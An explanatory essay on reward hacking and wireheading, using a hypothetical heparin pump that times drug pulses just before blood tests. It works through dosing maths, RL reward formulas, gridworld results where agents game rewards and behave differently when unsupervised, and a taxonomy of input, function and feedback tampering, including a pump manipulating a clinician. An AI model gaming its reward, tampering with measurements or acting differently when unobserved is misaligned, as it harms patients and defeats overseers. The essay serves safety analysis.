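# Wireheading and Reward Gaming in Autonomous Medical Systems

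## What did the medical safety literature warn about?

Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a learning system earns a high score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure. Early examples came from video games. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in January 2019, describes a hypothetical hospital example. A machine controls a patient's infusion of heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and staff check the infusion with a blood test every few hours. The machine might learn to give a pulse of heparin immediately before each test, so that every reading looks good even though the patient lacks the stable, long-term control the treatment was meant to provide. The paper calls this "hacking the reward function" or "wireheading".

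Challen and colleagues described the scenario in three sentences and one row of a table. They wrote for clinical safety professionals and researchers who build medical AI, and readers need some knowledge of both fields to follow the example.

### Why heparin needs watching

Doctors have used unfractionated heparin, the original form of the drug, since the 1930s, but newer anticoagulants have replaced it for many uses. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* (Gouin-Thibault, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is now used mostly in heart surgery, intensive care and severe kidney disease, where patients often run a high risk of both clotting and bleeding. Heparin is a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths that bind to many proteins besides antithrombin, the one through which it mainly acts. The same dose can therefore have quite different effects in two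 patients, or in one patient on two days. The drug also wears off fast, with a half-life of 60 to 90 minutes at usual intravenous doses.

Too little heparin lets a clot grow or return, and too much causes bleeding. Gouin-Thibault and colleagues describe a randomised trial that shows the harm of underdosing. Of the 57 patients who received intermittent injections under the skin, 11 had another clot, compared with 3 of the 58 on a continuous intravenous infusion. Most of the patients who received injections fell short of the target at first.

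Laboratories cannot measure the concentration of heparin in the blood directly, according to *Predicting Therapeutic Response to Unfractionated Heparin Therapy*, so clinicians use a surrogate, usually the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT). This is the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot after the laboratory triggers clotting. A common regimen starts with a single dose of 80 units of heparin per kilogram of body weight, followed by 18 units per kilogram per hour. A new infusion takes roughly six hours to settle, as *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism* explains. Smythe, Priziola and colleagues (2016), in *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants*, suggest testing every six hours until two results in a row fall within the target range, then once a day, which leaves the value unknown between tests.

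The aPTT is a rather poor surrogate even when no machine is gaming it. Inflammation can shorten it, and some antibodies lengthen it without a matching increase in bleeding risk. Laboratories use more than 300 combinations of reagent and instrument, which can give very different results for the same amount of heparin. The traditional target, 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal value, comes from a 1970s study of 234 patients, and the reagents used then are no longer in use. No randomised trial has verified the range, according to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*.

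Smythe and colleagues call the evidence for monitoring "surprisingly weak". They cite a pooled analysis of patients who started on at least 30,000 units a day, in which clots recurred within 90 days in 6.3% of those whose early aPTT was too low and in 7% of those whose aPTT was in range. The confidence interval for the comparison (an odds ratio between 0.2 and 4) is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction, so the result does not prove the test useless. But even a controller that held the aPTT perfectly steady would be controlling a number whose link to clots and bleeds is uncertain.

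### The pump as a learning system

The imagined pump uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions, and the pump can illustrate each one.

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the software that sets the dose. An *action* is one of those decisions, such as raising the rate, lowering it, giving a single large dose or doing nothing. The agent bases each decision on a *state*, its summary of the situation, which might include the last aPTT result, the time since that result, the current infusion rate and the patient's weight. Its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.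 "If the last aPTT was low, raise the rate" is a crude policy, and "give a pulse shortly before the next test" is another.

The *reward function* turns what the pump has on record into a number. A designer might choose a high number when the aPTT falls inside the target range and a low one when it falls outside. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total of these numbers over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

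where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The patient's health appears nowhere in this sum. The designer wants a patient who neither clots nor bleeds, cannot measure that hour by hour, and uses the aPTT reading as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the goal.

Clinicians often describe good control as *time in therapeutic range*, the share of time that a patient's value stays within the limits they consider safe and effective. With a test every six hours, anyone who calculates it has four readings a day and must make assumptions about the values in between. The pulse strategy exploits the hours between tests, which a rule based only on the readings does not score.

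In *offline* reinforcement learning, the pump's program learns its policy from records of the doses clinicians gave past patients and the test results that followed, without trying anything on patients while it learns. In *online* learning, the pump keeps changing its policy while attached to patients, using the results of its own doses. Riachi and colleagues point out that many healthcare applications use records because trying out a policy on patients is infeasible or even unethical.

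The study behind the scenario was offline. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, used retrospective data from MIMIC II, a public database of intensive care records, to train an algorithm that produced individual heparin doses with a clinician in the loop. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that their reward was high when the aPTT after a dose lay between 60 and 100 seconds. Researchers had therefore used the proxy in the warning, but the pulses are hypothetical. Challen and colleagues cite the study beside the heparin examples in their table as the source of the idea of a heparin-dosing algorithm, not as evidence that Nemati and colleagues had caught their algorithm gaming its reward. Challen and colleagues added the autonomy and continuous learning themselves.

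### Where the warning sits among the other hazards

Their table sorts eleven safety issues by when the authors expected them to matter. The four short-term issues concern systems that classify or predict. Such a system may meet patients unlike those in its training data, treat harmless and fatal errors the same, give no reasons for its output, or answer when it should decline. The medium-term issues arise from use in a clinic. Busy clinicians stop checking a system that is usually right, old data entrench old practice, and a poor prognosis leads to less treatment, which makes the prognosis come true.

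Reward hacking is in the long-term group, along with three other hazards of autonomous systems that keep learning. The text illustrates each hazard with a heparin example.

- *Negative side effects*: the pump really does keep the patient in range, but managing the infusion so carefully delays other medicines.
- *Unsafe exploration*: the harm comes from the experiments, as when a pump tries dangerously large doses to find out whether they bring the aPTT under control faster.
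- *Unscalable oversight*: the pump's strategies may be sound, but supervising them takes more blood tests than anyone can afford.

Reward hacking makes the reading itself misleading. A nurse looking at the pulsing pump's chart would see a well-controlled patient, whereas a delayed antibiotic or a huge dose leaves an entry that somebody could question.

The four categories come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might switch off its own vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper also listed a fifth problem, the mismatch between training data and later use. Challen and colleagues moved this problem to the short-term list because medicine already had examples, including a model for predicting acute kidney injury that gave more false alarms as the condition became rarer.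 The word "wireheading" also comes from the 2016 paper, which used it for something narrower than reward hacking in general.

Riachi and colleagues later gave a second medical example of the same worry, an agent that chooses tests as well as treatments and loses reward when test results are bad. Such an agent might stop suggesting regular blood tests, because a worsening infection would not reduce its reward if nobody measured it. They noted that existing research had confined agents to narrow treatment choices, such as fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, so this hazard too applied to systems that nobody had yet built.

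### How much the authors claimed

Challen and colleagues described the long-term issues through "hypothetical scenarios". They judged autonomous systems to be a long way from practical use in medicine and called the issues "merely theoretical in medicine" at the time. Their paper includes a box of quality-control questions for people who assess medical AI, but the questions cover only the short- and medium-term hazards, and none is about what a system's reward function measures.

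They did claim that such problems had appeared in test environments, citing *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, built a set of simulated worlds, none larger than ten squares by ten. Each world has a reward function, which gives the agent its reward, and a "performance function", which the agent never sees. The performance function scores the agent on what the designers actually wanted, so a gap between the two scores indicates a problem.

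In the boat race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. In the tomato garden, the agent earns points for every plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. One square holds a bucket, and if the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered even if it has dried out.

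Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both moved back and forth on the arrow tile and both stood in the bucket, earning high reward but poor performance scores. A third world is arguably closer to the heparin pump. In it, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. The agent can tell whether the supervisor is there, and both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues compared this to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

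The designers put the loopholes there on purpose and said that failure was to be expected, because neither algorithm had any way to guess a goal that its reward left out. The experiment shows only that ordinary training will find such a loophole and settle into it, without malice or cleverness. The citation also covers slightly less than Challen and colleagues implied. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has worlds for side effects, reward gaming and unsafe exploration, but its authors left out scalable oversight because they found it hard to express on a grid.

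Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later turned the same worlds into text and tested four language models on them without further training. In the tomato garden, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score. In the boat race, it fell into the back-and-forth loop and earned 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed round the track properly and earned 24.07. Because the loop earned less visible reward than sailing the course, it looks more like confusion than reward gaming. The prompts also withheld the goal, which may explain some of the failures. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without the instruction. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the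 gap between visible reward and hidden score widened.

None of these agents has dosed a patient, and a gridworld task is very different from controlling an infusion. The heparin warning therefore leaves three questions open. Given how heparin behaves in the body, would a controller rewarded on aPTT readings earn more reward by pulsing the drug than by infusing it steadily? Is "wireheading" the right word for a pump that doesn't tamper with the blood test or the scoring? Has any medical system done anything like this, in a simulation or on a ward?

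## Would a heparin controller really game its reward?

Whether heparin pulses would increase the reward depends on its exact formula, which Nemati and colleagues published in full. Challen and colleagues cite the paper without Nemati's name, listing Ghassemi first, but the title, conference and page numbers match. The study's records ran for up to 48 hours, although Challen and colleagues describe the work as optimising a "heparin loading regime", which suggests only the opening dose.

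### The reward in the original study

Nemati and colleagues started with the records of 4,470 intensive care patients who had received heparin by intravenous infusion, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They divided each record into hourly steps. At each step, the algorithm recommended one of six dose levels. The design allowed a clinician to approve or overrule each recommendation.

The target range of 60 to 100 seconds was the one in use at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Ghassemi, Richter and colleagues (2014), in *A data-driven approach to optimized medication dosing*, had already used it to study first doses of heparin, and they were careful not to claim that it was better than other hospitals' ranges. Nemati and colleagues turned it into this reward:

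r = 2/(1 + e^−(aPTT − 60)) − 2/(1 + e^−(aPTT − 100)) − 1

The first fraction rises from 0 to 2 as the aPTT passes 60 seconds, and the second does the same at 100. At 80 seconds the first is almost exactly 2 and the second almost exactly 0, so the reward is 2 − 0 − 1 = +1. At 40 seconds both are close to 0 and the reward is −1. The reward changes abruptly around 60 seconds, from −0.99 at 55 to +0.99 at 65. In practice, it depends almost entirely on whether the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds.

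Nemati and colleagues wanted to maximise the fraction of time a patient spends in range, but staff test the aPTT only every four to six hours, so most hourly steps have no reading. They filled the gaps by "sample-and-hold", carrying the last value forward until a new one arrived. They do not say clearly whether the carried values also earned reward. Their description allows the reward to be missing at all but one of a patient's time steps, which suggests that only real tests counted. If carried values did count, a reading of 80 seconds would earn +1 in the hour of the test and +1 in every hour until the next test.

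Either way, with a test every six hours, 48 hours of treatment come down to eight readings, each counted once or six times.

Time in therapeutic range, the usual clinical measure, has the same weakness. *Impact of time in therapeutic range (TTR) within the first 72 h* and *Comparative Analysis of Anticoagulation Stability in Critically Ill Patients Receiving Argatroban* both calculate it by assuming that the aPTT moves in a straight line from one test to the next. If every reading is 80 seconds, the patient scores 100%, even if the aPTT left the range between tests.

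### Six hours with a pulsing pump

The calculation below shows how far the controller's score could diverge from the patient's condition. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from patients.

Suppose a patient's aPTT is 35 seconds without heparin, heparin raises it in proportion to the amount in the blood, and the effect halves every 1.5 hours. Staff test exactly every six hours. The pump gives heparin only in a single pulse 30 minutes before each test, large enough to produce a reading of 80 seconds.

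A reading of 80 is 45 seconds above the starting value. The effect halves every 90 minutes, so half an hour earlier it was larger by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. That makes it 57 seconds, which puts the peak aPTT at about 92. The aPTT drops below 60 roughly 1.8 hours after the pulse and has fallen to about 39 by the time the next pulse is due. Every test scores +1, even though the patient is in range for 30% of the time and under-treated for the other 70%.

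Real heparin is more complicated. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (He and Mintz, 2023) cites evidence that the aPTT rises roughly linearly with heparin, which supports assuming that the two are proportional. It also describes saturating elimination, in which the body clears high concentrations at a nearly constant rate and exponential decay takes over only as the level falls. In the paper's model, the aPTT also returns to its baseline gradually instead of following the drug instantly. Both effects would probably slow the decline, so 30% is a rough figure. But with several half-lives between tests, the aPTT still has plenty of time to fall out of range.

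### Why prefer pulses to a steady infusion?

A steady infusion that holds the aPTT at 80 seconds also scores +1 at every test, so it ties with the pulsed strategy under this reward. Challen and colleagues explain how pulses could earn the maximum score, but not why a controller would choose them over good treatment. They write only that it "might stumble on" the strategy.

Even a tie is a problem, because the reward then doesn't favour the policy that is better for the patient, and chance during training decides which one the controller learns. Small additions to the reward could also make pulses score higher.

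The simplest reward term that would favor pulsing is a penalty for total dose, which a designer might well add to save money or discourage overdosing. To hold the aPTT 45 seconds above baseline for six hours, the steady infusion has to replace about 125 seconds' worth of effect as the body clears the drug. Each pulse has to restore only 53 seconds' worth, so pulsing uses about 43% as much heparin. Any penalty for dose, however small, would therefore give the pulsing policy the higher reward. The formula that Nemati and colleagues used has no term for dose.

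Pulses may also be more reliable than a constant infusion when the controller has not yet learned how the patient responds to heparin. According to He and Mintz, heparin's half-life ranges from 30 minutes to 2.5 hours, depending on the patient and the dose. In their model, a dose immediately adds its full amount to the concentration in every patient, while the level that a constant infusion eventually reaches depends on how fast the patient clears the drug. Clearance therefore has little effect on a test taken soon after a pulse.

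The toy model can quantify this. The table shows the results of using the infusion rate and pulse size that suit a half-life of 1.5 hours in patients who clear heparin faster or more slowly than that.

| Patient's half-life | Test reading on steady infusion | Test reading on pulses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 s | 62 s |
| 1 hour | 65 s | 73 s |
| 1.5 hours | 80 s | 80 s |
| 2.5 hours | 110 s | 92 s |

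The pulses pass in all four patients, while the infusion fails in the fastest and the slowest. This advantage would be brief, because a controller can correct the infusion rate after one or two results. Patients also differ in how strongly their aPTT responds to a given amount of heparin, but that uncertainty affects both policies equally. Still, on the first day of treatment, when half the readings may be taken before the controller knows the patient well, pulsing could earn more reward even if the reward did not penalize drug use.

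Other design choices favour the steady infusion. Each pulse is about 2.6 times what the infusion delivers in an hour, so a cap on the hourly dose could rule out pulsing, and a penalty for abrupt changes would lower its reward. A late test also hurts the pulsing policy but doesn't affect the steady one. Whether a controller would game this reward therefore depends on details missing from the original warning.

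### Could a learning system find the trick?

An offline learner, such as the one Nemati and colleagues trained, would have great difficulty gaming its reward. It can estimate the value of a dosing pattern only from patients who received something similar, and hospitals do not normally give heparin this way. In the standard regimen, the one large dose comes six hours before the first test, at the start of the interval rather than just before the test.

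Even those opening doses are mostly missing from the data. Of the 4,779 heparin patients whom Ghassemi and colleagues found in the same database, only 485 had a recorded initial dose, or bolus, and 353 of those met the conditions for analysis. In those 353 patients, the size of the bolus had no significant relationship with the aPTT at around six hours. One would expect this, because the drug has gone through four half-lives by then, but Ghassemi and colleagues suggest instead that patients who got a larger bolus also got a faster infusion. A learner trained on such records has almost no data showing how a bolus affects a test half an hour later.

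The study's design also made gaming harder. The algorithm received recent doses, recent aPTT values and about two dozen other facts about the patient, but not the time until the next test. It would have had to infer the schedule from past results, and because it worked in hourly steps, it could have timed a pulse only roughly.

Offline learners sometimes recommend actions that clinicians rarely take. Riachi and colleagues explain that the learners tend to overestimate the reward from actions missing from the records, because nothing in the data corrects the estimate. A learner might propose pulses for that reason, but this would be an error rather than gaming, which requires a correct estimate of how much reward the pulses bring.

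An online learner, by contrast, produces its own evidence. In the toy model, a dose given 30 minutes before a blood test still has 79% of its effect at the test, while one given 5.5 hours before has 8%. If a patient's readings are low and the pump varies its doses slightly, extra heparin late in the interval between tests will improve the next score about ten times as much as the same amount early on. Over many tests, trial and error could move more and more of the drug towards the end of the interval. The pump would not need to start with a full pulse or represent the test as something to fool.

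This would still be slow, since each patient supplies only about four rewards a day, and a pump that had already found a good steady infusion would gain little by changing it. But Challen and colleagues were warning about a pump that keeps learning on patients, and the mechanism makes sense for that kind of system.

### What later heparin studies rewarded

Riachi and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2018) reused the formula with an algorithm that could choose any dose instead of one of six levels. Lim, Park and Lee (2024) also adopted it in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, and describe it as widely used in later work.

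Lim and colleagues trained their algorithm on hourly records from 1,838 patients and restricted it to doses a clinician might plausibly have given. A second network estimated how likely clinicians were to choose each dose level, and the algorithm could not pick a level less than 30% as likely as the most common choice. Such a restriction would almost completely rule out rare pulses. The resulting policy chose high doses more often than the clinicians did, which they call a more aggressive strategy for maximising reward. They list relying on aPTT alone as one of the study's limitations.

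Other papers changed the reward. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* treats heparin as a single decision per patient, scored by the aPTT six hours after treatment starts. A controller that acts only once cannot add a pulse of heparin before the test. *OMG-RL* (2024) infers a reward from clinicians' dosing, on the theory that their choices reflect aims that a formula leaves out, and then checks whether the aPTT improves too. If clinicians keep infusions steady for good reason, a reward learned from them might capture that preference, but it could also capture their bad habits.

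None of these studies reports pulsing. If anything, the example patient that Nemati and colleagues present is evidence against it. The clinician overdosed the patient, stopped the drug, restarted it and stopped it again, and the patient's final aPTT was too low. The algorithm's suggestions began slightly above the average dose and settled at the average, which is close to a steady infusion.

However, one patient is weak evidence, and the main evaluations could hardly have revealed the problem. Nemati and colleagues grouped doses by how closely they matched the algorithm's advice and found that the closest matches had accumulated the most reward. Because they measured success by reward, a policy of well-timed pulses would have looked just as good. Lim and colleagues compared how often their policy and the clinicians chose each dose level, but they pooled all the hours, so their chart does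 not show when either chose large doses.

Lin and colleagues also compared departures from the algorithm's advice with the number of clotting and bleeding complications, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. This is a better check because clever timing can't disguise complications. The comparison still relied on past records, where the sickest patients may be both the hardest to dose and the most likely to have complications.

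Researchers usually evaluate systems for other medical uses from records too. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning. Only three tested their systems prospectively on people, and 45 relied entirely on historical data. In 43 of the 50, researchers rearranged irregular records into regular time steps, as Nemati and colleagues did.

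Frost and colleagues then tested the effect of this rearrangement on insulin dosing in 30 virtual patients whose treatment decisions came at irregular times. Algorithms trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated their training data. Yet when they evaluated policies trained on two-hour or four-hour blocks against the same processed records, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. These algorithms had learned from distorted data and were not gaming their reward, and the simulated decision times were more random than a real clinician's would be. But the result is directly relevant to heparin because it shows that a fault in how a system handles time can pass the usual retrospective check and appear only when someone runs the policy.

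### Closing the gap between tests

The simplest fix is to make the tests unpredictable. If staff in the toy model tested at a random moment in each six-hour cycle, the pulsing pump would pass about 30% of the time and average roughly −0.4 per test, while the steady infusion would still score +1.

The variation in test times has to be large. A pulse that takes the aPTT to 100 seconds keeps it in range for just over two hours, so the pulse could still work if the test were up to an hour early or late. Test times on ordinary wards may already vary enough. Ghassemi and colleagues found that the test meant for six hours typically took place between four and eight hours, and the one meant for twelve hours between nine and twenty. But irregular timing gives no protection if the controller has advance notice of a test. A pump that orders its own blood tests, or receives a message when a nurse prints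 the label, can wait for that signal and then give the pulse.

Random testing also has a clinical drawback, since a result is easiest to act on once a new infusion rate has had time to take full effect. A hospital could keep using its scheduled tests to adjust the dose and score the controller only on a few extra tests taken at random times.

More frequent testing works too. With a test every two hours, the same pulses would keep the patient in range for about 1.8 of every 2 hours, so passing the tests would be nearly the same as treating the patient. Continuous sensing leaves no gaps between tests, so the reward can penalize every dip. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes an insulin controller that works from a continuous sequence of glucose readings. Its reward falls as glucose moves away from 120 mg/dl and drops to −10 whenever the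 level leaves the range of 80 to 180.

The heparin studies had only intermittent blood tests, but a model of the patient can fill some of the gaps between them. He and Mintz estimate each patient's heparin concentration hour by hour from the doses given and the test results so far, then choose doses that should keep the predicted aPTT in range throughout. In a simulation with 25 patients, their best version kept patients in range 87.7% of the time, against 55.6% for a standard weight-based protocol. If a designer rewarded the predicted values as well as the measured ones, the long trough after each pulse would count against the controller. The reward would then depend on the model's accuracy, and Riachi and colleagues warn that a learning system can exploit a predictive model's errors to produce plans that look better than they are.

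## Is the heparin example wireheading?

Challen and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the word "wireheading", but that paper uses the term for interference with the machinery that produces the reward. A pump that times its pulses does not interfere with the blood test or the scoring rule, so by that definition the heparin example is reward hacking but not wireheading.

### From rats to software

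The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment at McGill University in the early 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher, was passing weak electric currents into rats' brains when he noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner, who published the discovery in 1954, then let the rat switch on the current itself, and it worked hard and persistently to do so. *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* reports that rats in these experiments pressed a lever up to 2,000 times an hour until they were exhausted. *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats will choose such stimulation over food and water.

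The science fiction writer Larry Niven imagined this as a human addiction. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and later stories, a "wirehead" has an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres, and most wireheads die from neglecting their basic needs.

AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" because a reinforcement learning agent also works for a signal. Food normally produces the rat's reward, but the electrode supplies it without food. The software equivalent would be a program that writes a high number into its own reward variable. The pulsing pump is more like a rat that drinks water sweetened with saccharin. Sweetness usually indicates sugar, and the rat's tongue is working properly, but the drink provides no energy.

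### How the cited paper uses the word

Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem", so wireheading is the narrower term. They list six ways that reward hacking can arise and apply the word "wireheading" to only one, "environmental embedding". Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent that can act broadly enough could give itself a high score by tampering with that hardware. Their example is a game-playing agent that alters the sensor that counts its points. They consider this form especially hard to prevent, and especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

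The heparin pulses fit a different entry on the list, "partially observed goals". In these cases, the agent has to bring the world into some state but can observe that state only imperfectly, so designers end up rewarding what it perceives. The pump is supposed to keep anticoagulation stable, but it gets only a few aPTT readings a day. Amodei and colleagues add that some function of the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that this function is often too complicated to use. For heparin, it would have to score the whole history of doses and results instead of each reading separately.

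Challen and colleagues define reward hacking correctly in their table, but in the text they treat "wireheading" as another name for it. The slip is understandable, since the 2016 paper discusses the two together in its review of earlier theory.

The categories in the 2016 list also overlap. It lists the cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes under partially observed goals, although shutting off a camera looks a lot like tampering with a sensor.

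### Tampering and gaming

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first released in 2019, drew the boundary more carefully. They separate the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes, and examine each part of the process that produces the observed reward. A simplified version of their notation is

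observed reward = R(O(S; Θᴼ); Θᴿ)

S is the state of the world, O turns that state into an observation, and R turns the observation into a number. Θᴼ describes how the measurement works, and Θᴿ contains the settings of the reward function. In the heparin case, S is the state of the patient's blood, O covers the sampling and the laboratory test, R is the formula that Nemati and colleagues used, and Θᴿ contains its two limits, 60 and 100 seconds.

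An agent can raise its reward by changing S, and the designers hope it will do this by treating the patient well. *Input tampering* means changing Θᴼ more than the designers intended. They have to allow some change, because a robot alters what its camera shows every time it turns its head. *Reward function tampering* means changing Θᴿ itself, the code that applies it, or the number that comes out. The designers expect the reward function to match their intentions under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the code alone. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as influencing the function by making one of those conditions fail.

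*Feedback tampering* is a form of reward function tampering. Designers often train or update a reward function using people's judgements, so an agent that corrupts those judgements changes the function indirectly.

A small grid world illustrates the difference. Its designers want the agent to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles hold the point values for rocks and diamonds, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The agent earns the most reward by setting both values to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds, which is function tampering. In another version, stepping on a tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent can fill its view with fakes, walk to the goal area and collect the reward, which is input tampering.

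Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming" from reward tampering in their introduction, which doesn't fit well with their later description of input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming". However, they then describe gaming that involves no tampering. A reward function may give an unintended high reward to certain states, and an agent can visit those states without affecting how anyone measures them. The state half an hour after a heparin pulse is one example.

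Researchers also differ on how broadly they define "wireheading", but neither of the following definitions covers the pulses. Everitt and colleagues use the word for interference with the reward function's code or output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) uses it for any manipulation of the measurement process, including how the reward is computed or observed.

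### Five versions of the pump

The distinctions are easier to see if we compare different ways the same pump could cheat. Suppose again that the patient's aPTT is 35 seconds without heparin.

| Version | What the pump changes | What reaches the reward function | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed pulses | The patient's blood, briefly | An accurate reading | Gaming |
| Diluted sample | The blood in the tube | A misleading reading | Input tampering |
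| Altered record | The stored test result | A false reading | Input tampering |
| Rewritten target | The limits in the formula | An accurate reading, scored against the wrong limits | Function tampering |
| Persuaded clinician | The judgement of the person who sets the limits | An accurate reading, scored against relaxed limits | Feedback tampering |

**Timed pulses.** The patient's aPTT really is 80 seconds when staff draw the blood. Any competent laboratory would get about the same result from a sample taken at that moment. The reward is therefore based on an accurate measurement, but from a half-hour that doesn't represent the rest of the patient's treatment.

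**Diluted sample.** Suppose the pump also flushes the catheter from which staff take blood. If it leaves enough saline in the line, the diluted sample will usually clot more slowly than the patient's own blood, and an under-treated patient may appear to be in range. The pump could also leave a little heparin in the line. This would produce the same reading as in the pulsing case, but it would be tampering with the input rather than gaming the reward, because the heparin would have gone into the tube instead of the patient.

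A pump that can write to the laboratory system changes a result from 45 seconds to 80 before the reward function reads it. This also misleads the clinicians, who use the same record. If the pump instead changed the reward itself from −1 to +1, it would be tampering with the function's output. Of these cases, that is the closest to the rat and its lever.

The pump could rewrite its target by changing the lower limit in the formula from 60 seconds to 30. It would then get +0.99 per test instead of −1 for a patient with an aPTT of 35 seconds, so it could stop giving heparin altogether. But the chart would show 35 seconds at every test, and a nurse would probably notice. That makes this literal case of wireheading easier to catch than the timed pulses, which produce a perfect chart.

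**Persuaded clinician.** A pump that presents accurate evidence of bleeding and recommends a lower target is working as intended. It would be tampering if it emphasised every sign of bleeding and hid every sign of clotting until the doctor relaxed the limits. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, that social media recommendation algorithms influence users' emotions to obtain more "likes". They argue that if this is true and the intended task is to provide useful content, existing systems already tamper with their reward. It is hard to decide in advance what counts as fair persuasion by the pump, because the classification depends on the conditions the designers assumed.

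### A pump that chooses when to be tested

Now suppose the pump can request its own blood tests and always requests them half an hour after a pulse. Every result is accurate, and the laboratory and the formula are unchanged. Is this still gaming?

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, whether the heparin example is wireheading depends on what the readings are supposed to represent. If each reading represents only the aPTT at the moment of sampling, the pump has not changed the measurement. If four readings a day are supposed to represent the whole day, the pump has changed which hours they represent, and the answer depends on how much freedom the designers meant to allow. Asking for the six-hour test at five hours stays within the variation that Ghassemi and colleagues found in hospital records, but blocking a nurse's order until the pump has given a pulse does not.

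Africa and Ting offer a more formal test. They call an action "task-focused" if it affects the observation only by changing the state of the world:

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Here o is the observation, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows the action. The equation means that once we know the state of the patient's blood, knowing what the pump did does not help us predict the reading. A heparin pulse passes this test, but diluting the sample fails it.

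Requesting a blood test also fails, because the request affects whether there is a reading. But the same is true when a well-behaved pump requests a test because it suspects a leak in the tubing. Africa and Ting count such an action as wireheading only when the agent chooses it to exploit the measurement. The equation doesn't include this extra condition, which is what distinguishes the two pumps.

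Permission is probably the most defensible basis for distinguishing reward gaming from wireheading. A pump that requests convenient tests within its designers' rules is gaming a badly designed reward, but one that obstructs other people's tests is interfering with the measurement. Designers who never wrote down such rules will have trouble telling which problem they have.

### Does the name matter?

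There is a reasonable case for the broad usage. A patient whose blood clots is no better off whether the pump caused it by diluting a sample or by timing its pulses well. In both cases the pump collected its reward without providing the treatment, and the clinician saw good numbers and a bad outcome. Comparing the pump's scores with actual clots and bleeds could expose any of the five versions, so an auditor could start without knowing which one to look for.

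Amodei and colleagues also saw value in studying these failures together, and some of their suggested remedies apply to both gaming and tampering. One is the "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that alerts people if the agent exploits it. A hospital could add a fictitious blood test to the pump's schedule and see whether the pump delivers a pulse beforehand, or leave a dummy laboratory record unlocked and see whether the pump edits it.

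These are good reasons to have a common term, but "reward hacking" already is one. If "wireheading" means the same thing, no short word is left for tampering.

The stronger argument for the narrow usage is that gaming and tampering need different fixes. Africa and Ting, whose experiments let language models grade their own work, argue that gaming requires a better-specified objective, while wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. In the heparin example, testing at random times means the pulses no longer increase the reward, but a pump that can edit the laboratory record can still change the results. Making the record read-only prevents the editing but does not affect the pulses.

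The repairs do overlap in places. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewards that depend on the full history of actions and observations. A reward function with access to the pump's log might withhold points both for gaming, when a pulse came just before a test, and for input tampering, when a flush came just before a sample. They point out that this doesn't generally work against function tampering, because a reward function that has been replaced can no longer penalize the agent.

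The label also affects which capabilities people worry about. The pulsing pump needs only control of the dose, which any autonomous pump has by definition. The other four need something more, such as access to a sampling line, a database or the pump's own settings, or influence over a doctor. A hospital that took "wireheading" literally might check that its pump had no such access or influence and wrongly conclude that the pump was safe.

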